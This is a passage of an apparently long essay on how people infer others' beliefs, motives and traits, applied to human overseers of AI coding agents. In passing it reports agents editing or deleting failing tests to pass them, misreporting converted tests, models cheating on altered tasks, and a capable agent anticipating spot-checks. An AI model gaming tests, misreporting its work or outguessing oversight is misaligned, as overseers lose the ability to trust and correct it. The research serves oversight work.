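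In simple scenes, cues can predict people's judgements almost as well as inverse planning does. In a maze experiment from their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues tested the rule that an agent wants whatever it last moved towards. The rule's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.96, against 0.97 for the best version of inverse planning. The rule and inverse planning differed mainly when the agent's last few steps were ambiguous. In those cases, people considered whether the agent had earlier gone round a wall or through a gap in it, which the rule could not take into account.

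All these figures measure agreement with people's judgements, not whether those judgements are right about the agent. The 2017 study also left out five scenarios because no rational student would have behaved that way, so it offers no evidence about how people interpret irrational behaviour. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan well when walking to lunch and much less well in other situations, yet still expect others to be rational in all of them.

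### Do language models act as if they had beliefs?

The method assumes that an agent's actions are consistent with a single set of beliefs. Training a network to predict text does not guarantee this. In September 2026, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested this assumption on nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden werewolves, and considered whether one player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and considered which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

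Every case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the thing was, as a number, on a five-step scale and as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 set terms for the decision in three ways:

- screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%
- screen or not, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one
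- accept or decline a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise

Someone who simply maximises the expected result would treat these three problems as the same and answer "yes" whenever the probability is above one third. Smolin and Wilder repeated the three problems with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. This was the supposed belief. For each decision prompt they used the rule

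log-odds of saying yes = a + b × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). They estimated a and b for each prompt from a set of training cases and required b to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. This restriction is important, because with a flexible enough rule one number could encode any behaviour whatever. Dennett makes a similar point about a lectern. Somebody could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. But everybody knew that already, and chose the belief and desire to fit.

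For new cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that are put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, made almost no difference.

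For the best models, the answer to the first probability prompt alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. An overseer might therefore learn a good deal by asking a capable model how likely a failing test is to be faulty, at least if the model has no reason to mislead.

The decision prompts are also a small causal test, because the experimenters set the payoffs. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, switched its answers close to the instructed thresholds under all three wordings. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision. So a belief-desire account predicted the effect of new payoffs well for the strongest model and less well for the others.

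The study covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, whereas a coding agent takes many steps and chooses among actions that nobody has listed. More importantly for an overseer, the study's prompts stated what the model was supposed to want, while a coding agent's desires are often uncertain. The results therefore support predicting a capable model's behaviour from its beliefs much more than they support guessing its aims. Smolin and Wilder also warn against assuming that language models form beliefs, or respond to evidence, by the same mechanisms as people.

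Whether this shows that the models really have beliefs depends on what a belief is. On a realist view, a belief is a fact about the inside of the believer, like a viral infection, and observers can only make educated guesses about it. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well enough. Dennett draws on both views. He says that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that the success of the predictions is an objective fact. He imagines a Martian who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares but still misses a real pattern, which is that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

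On that view, Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence that the strongest models have beliefs about kidney patients and werewolves. Smolin and Wilder don't insist on this, and accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. Overseers can make their forecasts without settling the question because, as Dennett noted about the chess computer, the calculation is the same whether one speaks of its beliefs or its store of information.

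### Many explanations for one action

A serious difficulty is that an observer can never work out both a belief and a desire from an action alone. In Dennett's example, a man is standing under a tree. We can infer that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Relying on his own answer would require another assumption, that he wants to tell the truth.

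The overseer's calculation above avoided the problem by considering only two hypotheses. Suppose we add a third, with a probability of 0.05, that the agent wants a working program but believes, rightly or wrongly, that this test is wrong. In that case it would edit the test 80% of the time. That leaves 0.85 for the ordinary case. After the same single edit, the probability that the agent aims only at passing is now 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.017), or 0.41 instead of 0.69, and the third hypothesis is equally likely.

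To separate these two explanations, the overseer could use a test whose expected answer the task description plainly confirms. An agent that edits tests because it thinks they are wrong should leave this one alone, but an agent that only wants to pass still has the same reason to edit it. More runs of the earlier kind would not separate the explanations very well.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inferring goals is an "ill-posed" problem, which observers can solve only with strong prior knowledge of what agents tend to want. Dennett supplies this knowledge by assuming that agents mostly have the beliefs and desires they ought to have. For people and animals, he can appeal to natural selection, which tends to produce creatures that want to survive and notice what matters to them. Training is a weaker guide to what a language model wants. For example, the Claude models that learned to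 guess passwords had picked up something that training rewarded but no developer intended.

Sometimes two interpretations may predict an agent's behaviour equally well even after every test. Dennett accepts this and says that there is then no fact about which is correct, though he thinks it hardly ever matters in practice for human beings. Overseers of a new AI system have more reason to worry, because they have seen it in far fewer situations than people have seen each other. Two interpretations of the system may fit every test so far but predict different behaviour on the first day of real use.

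### Agents that are not rational

Real agents also make mistakes. The number β accounts only for random ones, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. It does not cover a lasting bias, such as the weaker models' reluctance to bet. An observer can add a dislike of risk to the agent's desires, which Smolin and Wilder mention as a possible reading, or just record that the model turns down bets it should accept.

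According to Dennett, when an agent surprises people, they usually suppose first that it lacked some information, then that its goals were different, and they question its rationality last. Each exception they allow makes predictions harder to make and less certain. Eventually they stop predicting from beliefs and desires and return to the design stance, which here means learning how this particular agent tends to respond.

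That order may suit dealings with other adults, but it could mislead an overseer. The coding agent that deleted a failing test and reported the tests as converted may have meant to deceive, or it may have lost track of what it had done. An observer who doubts rationality only as a last resort will tend to find a motive. People don't have to reason this way, and they readily credit babies and pets with different kinds of minds. Burger and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental inference*, model such judgements by applying Bayes' rule to kinds of mind as well as to particular beliefs and goals. An overseer could similarly assign a probability, from the start, to the agent being prone to this sort of mistake.

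A very capable agent is hard to predict because the observer has to find the best move to predict it. Kryven (2018) found in *Attributed Intelligence* that people differ in how well they can do this even for other people. Participants solved mazes and judged how intelligent other solvers were. Good planners tended to credit efficient search, while poorer planners were more likely to credit finding the goal quickly, which could be luck. Likewise, an overseer who cannot see a trick in a task will not predict that the agent will use it, however well they understand what the agent wants. Working through another agent's options also takes time and attention, which people often don't have.

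### Whose belief is it?

A person's beliefs clearly belong to that person, but the beliefs we attribute to a language model could belong to at least three things. The first is the model, meaning the fixed weights that thousands of conversations share. The second is the instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. The third is the persona, the character that the model presents, which some accounts of training treat as the main source of the model's behaviour.

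The overseer's forecast depends on whether the aim carries over from run to run. In the worked case, one edit raised the predicted chance of an edit in the next run from 5.8% to 28%, assuming that the aim does carry over, as it would if it belonged to the weights. If each run instead acquires its own aim, with a 10% chance of a bad one, the edit is a warning about the rest of that run but gives no evidence about the next, so the forecast for the next run stays at 5.8%.

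Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated beliefs depend on the reasoning it writes before answering, using two models of different capability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about 30 cases per domain, five separate times per case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the answers to a case. Decisions made after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers given after another, but answers given after the same piece of reasoning were usually better predictors.

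In these models, then, a belief belonged partly to the weights and partly to the instance. The experiment did not examine personas, and aims may behave differently from beliefs. An overseer could investigate aims by giving an agent tasks with several failing tests. If an agent that edits the first test is much more likely to edit the second, but no more likely to edit tests in its next run, the aim probably belongs to the run.

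## Shortcuts when information and computation are limited

A driver approaching a junction has a second or two to predict what the other cars will do, and someone reviewing forty agent runs in a morning also has little time for each. Full inverse planning would take too long, so people need faster methods, which will sometimes give wrong answers.

Resource-rational analysis is one way to study such methods. The researcher defines a prediction problem, sets a limit on how much information the observer can process, and calculates which policy predicts best within that limit. If the best policy makes the same mistakes as people, those mistakes may be a side effect of a good shortcut. The analysis assumes that evolution, development or learning has roughly solved the problem, so the observer can follow the resulting policy without doing the calculation in their head. *Rational use of cognitive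 resources in human planning*, by Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, applies this approach to how people plan their own actions.

### Tracking what someone knows

Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, applied the method to theory of mind. Their task resembles the false-belief tests that psychologists give to children:

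1. Somebody puts an item into one of N boxes at random. The actor sees this with probability Pr(A).
2. With probability Pr(D), somebody then moves the item to a random box, which may be the same one. The actor never sees this.
3. The actor opens a box and gets a reward if the item is inside.

The observer sees everything and has to predict which box the actor will open. An actor who saw the first step nearly always opens the box from that step, and one who didn't see it picks at random.

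Let B be the first box, S the box where the item ends up, and Y the box that the actor opens. A is 1 if the actor saw the first step, and D is 1 if the second step took place. The observer's information about the actor is X = (A, D, B). An observer with limited capacity can't keep all of this, so it forms a compressed summary, Z, and predicts Y from Z and S together. The best summary is the one that solves this problem:

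maximise I(Y; Z | S) subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

Here I(X; Z) is how much information about X the summary keeps. It can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. C is the observer's capacity. I(Y; Z | S) is how much the summary adds to the prediction for an observer who already knows S, the item's location. Information theorists call this setup an information bottleneck. Quillien and Taylor-Davies don't count S against the observer's capacity because the observer has other reasons to track the item, such as wanting it.

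One possible summary records only whether the actor knows where the item is. The actor knows if A = 1 and D = 0, and otherwise counts as ignorant. If the actor knows, the observer predicts box S, which it can look up in its own picture of the world. This is called factive mindreading because people can only know things that are true. A richer summary records the belief itself, such as "thinks the item is in box 2".

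The main simulations used three boxes, with Pr(A) = 0.2 and Pr(D) = 0.05. For an actor who never makes a mistake, marking knowledge takes 0.70 bits and adds 0.25 bits of information about the actor's choice. Recording every belief takes 1.04 bits and adds 0.27. Marking knowledge therefore provides 94% of the benefit with about two thirds of the bits. Recording beliefs adds so little more because they usually match what the observer already knows. The actor sees the first step and misses a second one only once in 100 rounds.

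In the simulations, low-capacity observers stored information about A and D, but only observers above a certain capacity stored information about B. The factive policy was most common when unseen moves were rare, and it became more common with more boxes, because recording beliefs then took more capacity. It did not emerge when the observer had to use capacity to learn where the item was.

The table shows what observers with capacities of 0, 0.5 and 1 predicted.

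| Situation | What the actor does | Zero capacity | Low capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor knows | Opens the item's box | Leans towards the item's box | Item's box | Item's box |
| Actor saw nothing | Opens any box | Leans towards the item's box | Any box | Any box |
| False belief | Opens the first box | Leans towards the item's box | Almost any box | First box |
| Belief true by luck | Opens the item's box | Leans towards the item's box | Almost any box | Item's box |

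In the last row, somebody takes the item out of its box and puts it back while the actor isn't looking. The low-capacity observer does worse here than the observer with no capacity, which always gives the item's box a probability of about 46%. The low-capacity observer stops treating the actor as knowing where the item is when it leaves the box, and cannot reverse this when the item returns. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques also fail in this situation, although they succeed in similar ones where the actor really knows where the item is. The model fits young children less well, because in false-belief tests they expect the actor to go to the item's real location, while the low-capacity observer only slightly favours that location.

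Adults can pass all these tests, but they may still track knowledge by default. When unseen moves were rare, the high-capacity observers in the simulations recorded a belief only if the actor had missed a move. In the three-box example, this takes 0.80 bits instead of 1.04, with no loss of accuracy. Response times are some evidence that adults do the same. People judge what someone knows at least as fast as they judge what someone believes. Judging knowledge should be slower if they first worked out the belief and then checked it against the facts.

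Suppose a coding agent reads a settings file and a colleague then changes the file. An overseer who tracks the agent's beliefs will expect it to use the old values, while one who tracks only its knowledge will realise that it no longer knows the settings but won't have a clear prediction of what it will do. Tracking only knowledge, the factive shortcut, works well when the observer and the agent have much the same picture of the world. An agent that sees only a prompt and a few files may share less of the overseer's picture than a colleague in the same office does.

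Observers who reuse their own picture of the situation may also find it hard to ignore what the agent can't know. Roth, Marsella and Barsalou (2022), in *Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind*, asked 60 people which way an agent searching a maze for a book would turn. Those who had been shown the book's location, which was hidden from the agent, more often explained their prediction from their own point of view. They also predicted more often that the agent would turn towards the book, but this difference was not statistically significant, with only 20 people in each group.

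Factive mindreading uses a causal model rather than just a correlation, because it represents how seeing something leads to knowing it and acting on it. The model is missing one part, so a factive observer can correctly predict the effect of letting the actor watch the first step but not the effect of secretly moving the item.

### Scripts

Observers can also ignore an agent's beliefs and desires. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. An observer who knows this script can predict when a pedestrian will cross without knowing where the pedestrian is going.

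Their system, ROTE, gives a language model a record of an agent's actions and has it write many short programs that could have produced them. ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' rule, as inverse planning does with goals. A program scores well if it would have chosen most of the actions the agent took, and ROTE runs the best programs to predict the next action. Further predictions take very little computation because a program already specifies what the agent would do, whereas an observer who knows only the agent's goal must still work that out.

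To test ROTE on human behaviour, Jha and colleagues had 10 people act out 10 routines in a grid world with coloured blocks. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a run and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as these observers, and more accurate than a system that inferred beliefs and goals. ROTE did better than the observers on some repetitive routines, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but much worse at predicting a clockwise patrol or someone moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

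These results show that scripts can predict behaviour well, but not that people use them. The players had been told to follow routines, which favours a system that looks for routines. Jha and colleagues also say that it remains to be tested whether people's reasoning has the same structure as ROTE's programs.

A script can predict how a pedestrian will respond to some changes, such as the light turning red. It is less useful if the crossing closes for good, because the pedestrian's next move then depends on where they wanted to go.

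### Learned sequences

An even simpler predictor only records which actions tend to follow which. Thornton and Tamir (2021), in *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, asked people how likely one everyday action was to follow another, and compared the answers with actual rates from four large datasets. People were accurate in all five studies, partly because they could draw on their general knowledge of the actions. These transition rates are correlations about people in general, so they don't show whether preventing the first action would prevent the second, or what a particular person will do.

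Repeated games show how well people learn one opponent's habits. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) had people play against computer opponents with fixed patterns. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from 218 of these players. Each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots, which followed its rule 90% of the time.

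| What the bot's next move depended on | Bots | Players' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own or the player's previous move | 4 | 58–67% |
| Its previous move and whether it won, lost or tied | 2 | 40–41% |
| The previous result and how it had last changed its move | 1 | 34% |

Guessing wins 33% of rounds, and a player who knew the rule could win about 90%. People therefore learned the simple patterns fairly well, but learned little about the next two bots and apparently nothing about the last. Brockbank and Vul found a similar limit when bots instead exploited patterns in people's moves. People changed their simple patterns but not the more complicated ones.

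The players may have failed to think of the right rule, to check it against the bot's moves, or to act on it. Cross and colleagues investigated this with a system that uses a language model to propose rules in words and keeps those that predict well. Its results resembled people's against six of the seven bots. When they gave it the bot's strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of them, so its main difficulty was proposing the right rule. People may have the same difficulty, although this experiment can't show that. If they do, longer records of an agent's behaviour won't help overseers much unless somebody also suggests what to look for.

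### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

Fixed patterns are less useful against an opponent who is also trying to predict you. Researchers describe reasoning about opponents in levels. A level-0 player learns from its own wins and losses without modelling the opponent. A level-1 player predicts the opponent's next move from past moves and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player assumes that the opponent is reasoning at level 1, and chooses the best reply to the move such an opponent would make.

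Suppose your opponent has mostly been playing rock. At level 1 you expect rock and play paper. A level-2 opponent expects your paper and switches to scissors. To win, you have to expect the scissors and play rock, which takes level-3 reasoning.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and a set of language models play the same two games. In rock, paper, scissors, 184 people played 40 rounds against a program at each of levels 0, 1 and 2. The researchers used a statistical model to infer from each player's moves what level the player thought the opponent was on. People adapted well to the level-0 program, partly to level 1 and not to level 2. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 adapted to all three. They also scored higher than people against every opponent, and their advantage grew with the opponent's level.

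The comparison was uneven because people had three seconds per move, while GPT-5 received the history of choices in writing. The inferred levels are also uncertain. The main analysis left out the 45% of rounds in which players had no clear belief about their opponent, and players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher. However, the roughly 80 people classified by the model as the deepest reasoners recognised all three kinds of opponent better than chance.

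People did better in the other game, which has an employee who can work or shirk and an employer who can pay to inspect. Sixty-seven people played 150 rounds as the employee against a level-2 program. Their choices best fitted a model of someone who considers how their behaviour will influence the employer's expectations. They earned about as much as GPT-5.

An overseer who spot-checks an AI system's work is in the employer's position. Neither people nor language models played the employer in this study, but the rock, paper, scissors results give some reason to worry that a capable agent could predict the checks better than a hurried overseer could predict the agent.

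### Hidden motives in new situations

People can also predict what somebody will do in a situation they have never seen that person in. In *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior*, Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 127 people aged 10 to 20, using a task from earlier research on adults.

The participants watched a player choose whether to share or keep some coins in 16 games, each against a new opponent, and predicted each choice. Two payoffs varied from game to game: the player's payoff for keeping while the opponent shared, and for sharing while the opponent kept. A greedy player looked only at the first payoff and kept the coins when it was high, while a cautious player looked only at the second and shared when it was high. Both shared in half the games, so knowing how often they shared did not help participants predict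 their choices.

Two other players followed the same rules in reverse. For example, one shared only when the payoff for being the sole sharer was low. These rules are just as simple as the originals, so someone who learned only the statistical pattern should have predicted all four players equally well. Participants were right 74.5% of the time about the greedy and cautious players but only 42.4% of the time about the reversed ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Their expectations about human motives helped them predict players that had such motives but misled them about the reversed players.

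Participants seem to have considered only a few motives when predicting what players would do. Vigil-Escalera and colleagues compared several statistical models of how participants made their predictions. A model based on four possible motives fitted 122 of the 127 participants better than one that treated every game as unrelated. The fit improved further when the model allowed each participant to use only some of the motives, most often two. Older participants were more likely to use more than one.

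The adults in the earlier research also most often used two motives. Those who used more made better predictions but took longer, much like the trade-off in the box task. Most adults (87%) included greed in their mental models, but only 21% included risk aversion. As a result, they predicted the greedy player's choices with 87% accuracy and the cautious player's with only 56%. People were also more likely to attribute a motive to others if they had it themselves.

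In another experiment from that research, adults first predicted the choices of a greedy or a cautious player, then faced the same player in the inspection game, this time as the employer with the player as the employee. A greedy employee would shirk for the extra gain, while a cautious one would work to avoid being caught. Participants were willing to pay an average of $20.10 to inspect the greedy player and $15.11 to inspect the cautious one. Participants had never seen either player work or shirk, and the two players had shared equally often, so the difference probably came from the motives participants inferred.

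### Which kind of predictor people use

An experimenter can tell a correlational predictor from a causal one only in cases where their predictions differ. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested such a case with a commuter on a simple map. Participants saw the commuter take the same route home either two or eight times, and then a shortcut opened. Someone relying on the record of past trips would predict the old route, while someone who assumed the commuter wanted to get home quickly would predict the shortcut. Among participants who had seen two trips, 94% predicted the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight.

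Participants were probably too confident in the commuter's planning. In research on virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. Participants did know about habits, since about half of them mentioned habit or routine in their explanations after learning that the commuter had kept to the old route, but they didn't give it enough weight beforehand.

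Studies of learning by observation also compare the two kinds of predictor. A learner can copy another person's choices, or infer the person's goals and choose accordingly. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* reports evidence that people infer what the other person values. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* found that people switch between the two strategies. The model that best described their behaviour gave more weight to inferred goals when those inferences were more reliable.

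People therefore seem to use both correlations and causal models to predict others. They learn correlations well, and these are enough for familiar actions and for opponents with simple, stable habits. When the situation changes, people tend to rely on a causal model of what the other person wants and knows, often with only one or two motives. There is less evidence about what they do when they are short of time or attention. According to Quillien and Taylor-Davies, adults under cognitive load make mistakes in the same situations as factive observers, which suggests that they simplify the causal model instead of abandoning it.

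The shortcut, the reversed players and the switch to the inspection game are the best evidence that people use causal models, because someone relying on past frequencies would have answered differently. Accurate predictions of ordinary sequences could come from either method. But none of these experiments asked people about the same feature of an agent both when they observe it and when someone sets it, as Waldmann and Hagmayer did with blood substances. The evidence that people can use an agent's motive to predict its behaviour in a new situation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can predict what happens when they change something about the agent.

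## Character traits as predictors

The people who paid more to inspect a greedy player than a cautious one had inferred something lasting about each player from earlier choices and used it to predict behaviour in a new setting. Psychologists call this trait inference when the lasting thing is a disposition such as honesty, caution or laziness. Predicting from a trait takes little effort, because an overseer who has decided that a coding agent is careless can expect carelessness on every task without working out each time what the agent believes or wants. But the trait leaves out the situation, which may have caused the behaviour the overseer first saw.

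### Mistaking the situation for the person

*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines correspondence bias as the tendency to infer a person's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. In a 1967 experiment, Ned Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judge what the writers really thought. Some students learned that the writer had chosen the side, while others learned that a debate coach had assigned it.

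Readers should infer almost nothing about a writer's opinion from an assigned essay. Suppose 10% of writers support Castro, and when a coach assigns a pro-Castro essay, 95% of supporters and 90% of opponents write one. By Bayes' rule, such an essay raises the probability that its writer supports Castro from 10% to 10.5%. If writers choose freely, and 90% of supporters but only 5% of opponents write a pro-Castro essay, the probability rises to 67%. The readers in the experiment did infer less from assigned essays than from chosen ones, but they still thought the writers of assigned essays partly believed what they had written.

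Gilbert and Malone trace the bias to four mistakes. Sometimes observers don't know about the situation. In a mock quiz show, some participants wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge and others had to answer them. Onlookers concluded that the question-writers were brighter, although the experimenters had assigned the roles arbitrarily. Observers may also fail to see the situation as the actor sees it. A senator who defends abortion rights to a women's organisation reveals little about her convictions, but the same speech would reveal more if she mistakenly believed she was addressing Catholic priests. In Vaid's experiments with teams of coding agents, an overseer who had not read the sentence about accepted code would have missed the cause of much of the cheating.

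Knowing the situation can also distort what an observer sees. In one study, participants watched a silent film of a woman being interviewed and were told that the topic was either sex or politics. Among those who learned the topic after the film, the ones told it was sex made allowance for it and judged her a less anxious person than the ones told it was politics. Among those who knew the topic beforehand, the ones told it was sex judged her more anxious, apparently because they expected nervousness and so saw more of it.

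Observers may also lack the attention to correct a first impression. According to Gilbert and Malone, people usually infer a trait first, with little effort, and then make a more effortful adjustment for the situation. In one experiment, participants watched a nervous woman while subtitles gave the topics of her conversation. Most allowed for embarrassing topics when judging her character, but participants who had to memorise words at the same time did not, even when the words were the topics themselves. A reviewer who has to read forty agent runs in a morning could likewise know every prompt and still not allow for it when judging the agent. The error reverses when people set out to judge how stressful a topic is. They start from the topic and, when distracted, fail to allow for the person's character.

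The remaining mistake is to misjudge how strongly a situation affects people, despite knowing about it. The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments.

### Milgram's forecasters

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men for what they believed was a study of memory. The experimenter told each man to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time on a row of 30 that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and then stopped answering. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

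Milgram also gave 14 psychology students a detailed description of the experiment and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. Their estimates of how many would reach the last switch ranged from 0 to 3, with a mean of 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men reached it, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Psychiatrists who read the plan did even worse. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that the 62.5% obedience rate in a slightly different version of the experiment was 500 times the psychiatrists' estimate. A forecast of 1.2% for each of Milgram's 40 men gets a Brier score of 0.63, which is worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time.

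The students predicted how people in general would behave, so they did not infer anyone's traits. But an observer with their expectations would conclude that each obedient man was unusually cruel. Gilbert and Malone point out that the same observer would also misjudge the 14 men who refused. Refusing was less common than obeying, so it revealed more about the person, but the observer would think these men had done what anyone would do.

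Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam and colleagues analysed the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter, and found that 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) did so. The rate varied enormously between versions:

| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Somebody else works the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Learner pounds on the wall (the 1963 experiment) | 26 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
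| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow participants, both accomplices, refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Differences between the recruits are very unlikely to explain this range. The students' 1.2% would have been a good forecast for the last row, where nobody told the participants to increase the shocks. Perhaps the students predicted what people would do if left to themselves, and gave the experimenter's orders almost no weight.

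Learning the result of Milgram's experiment only partly improves people's predictions. In *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (Mazzocco and Reitler, 2025), 414 adults read a vivid first-person account of the experiment and predicted when they and the average person would stop. Half of them first learned that 65% of Milgram's participants had obeyed to the end. The Jerusalem Post reports that, on a scale from 1 to 31, people expected to stop at about 7 themselves and thought the average person would stop at about 12. Both forecasts are far below the twentieth switch, the earliest at which any of the men in the 1963 experiment stopped. Those who knew the 65% figure gave higher forecasts for the average person, but not significantly higher ones for themselves.

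Milgram's data have serious weaknesses. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that recordings show the experimenter often going beyond the four scripted phrases. In *Why (almost) everything you know about Milgram is wrong*, Rhodes (2018) reports the psychologist Stephen Reicher's further objections that more than half of the participants across all versions disobeyed, and that nobody continued after the fourth phrase, the only direct order. Reicher concludes that people were choosing between the experimenter's appeals and the learner's, and had no general tendency to follow orders.

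These criticisms also affect the comparison with the forecasts. The students imagined men who believed in the shocks and heard only the scripted phrases, which was not true of all the real participants. This difference may explain part of the gap between the forecast of 1.2% and the actual 65%, but probably not most of it. When Milgram asked the men how painful the last shocks had been, their average rating was 13.42 out of 14.

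### How consistent people are

Situations don't determine everything, since 14 of the 40 men in the same situation refused to go on. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) started a long argument among psychologists about how well traits predict such differences. According to *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009), Mischel observed that scores on personality questionnaires rarely correlated at more than 0.20 to 0.30 with anything measured in another way. Richard Nisbett later raised the limit to 0.40. A person's behaviour in one situation can also correlate weakly with their behaviour in another. But in 1986 Ziva Kunda and Nisbett reported that people greatly overestimated the consistency of social behaviour such as friendliness, though they judged the consistency of abilities fairly well.

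A low correlation between single acts is compatible with a trait that predicts well on average. Suppose that any two honest or dishonest acts correlate at r = 0.20 across people, and that an observer averages n acts by each person. The average then correlates with one further act at

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

and with the average of n further acts at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Acts observed | Correlation with the next act | Correlation with the average of as many new acts |
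|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

The observer becomes very good at predicting averages, but the correlation between their predictions and single acts cannot exceed √0.20, or about 0.45, because most of what determines a single act is specific to the occasion.

Funder replies to Mischel that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 are useful even for single predictions. With correlations of that size, 65% to 70% of predictions between two outcomes are right, compared with 50% for guessing. They are also about as large as the effects in some famous demonstrations of the power of situations. Funder also cites a study in which people's average levels of various behaviours had a stability of about 0.80, while their individual patterns, such as being dominant at work but not at home, had a stability of only about 0.30. So a more detailed description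 of somebody may rest on much weaker evidence than a simple one.

Funder also doubts that people generally underestimate the power of situations. If they did, the large effects of small changes to a situation would constantly surprise them, but parents, teachers and governments are more often disappointed by how little their efforts achieve. Gilbert and Malone partly agree. They say social psychologists choose situations whose power people will underestimate, because those make interesting experiments, so the experiments can't show how common the mistake is in ordinary life.

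The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. If one coding agent cheats in 10% of runs and another in 20%, the second will almost certainly cheat more often over 200 runs each. But if each does a single run, there is an 18% chance that only the second cheats, an 8% chance that only the first does, and a 74% chance that both do or neither does. An overseer can use the difference in rates to choose between the agents or to decide how many runs to check, but it is of little help in deciding whether a particular run needs reading.

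An average also describes only the situations that went into it. GPT-5 cheated on most of the altered repair jobs but on hardly any of the altered puzzles, so a single overall rate would have been wrong for both. Gilbert and Malone describe the night manager of an inner-city shop, whose job would make anyone distrustful. Customers who attribute this to the manager's character are wrong about the cause, but they predict the manager's behaviour very well because they only meet at the shop. Gilbert and Malone add that people often choose situations that suit them, so a banker's cautious manner at work may well reflect a cautious person. AI systems have less of this choice, since they mostly do the tasks people assign them. An overseer who moves an agent to a new kind of project therefore has little reason to expect its old average to hold.

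People have some accurate knowledge of which behaviours go together. In a 1986 study by Epstein and Teraspulsky, people estimated how closely pairs of behaviours were related, such as keeping a tidy desk and taking thorough notes. Their average estimates correlated with the real figures at 0.96 for conscientiousness, 0.82 for friendliness and 0.57 for extraversion. Semin and Krahé (1988), in *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, suspected that this accuracy came from knowing the language. They asked 60 students to rate only how similar the descriptions of the behaviours were in meaning, and these ratings correlated with the real figures almost as well, at 0.86, 0.68 and 0.61.

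This is consistent with Kunda and Nisbett, since people can rank the pairs correctly and still overestimate how closely each pair is related. But Semin and Krahé's result raises a problem for overseers. Trait words fit human behaviour, perhaps because people have long used them to describe each other. Deleting a failing test and overstating one's success both sound dishonest, but that alone does not show that a model which does one will do the other.

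### Personality tests for language models

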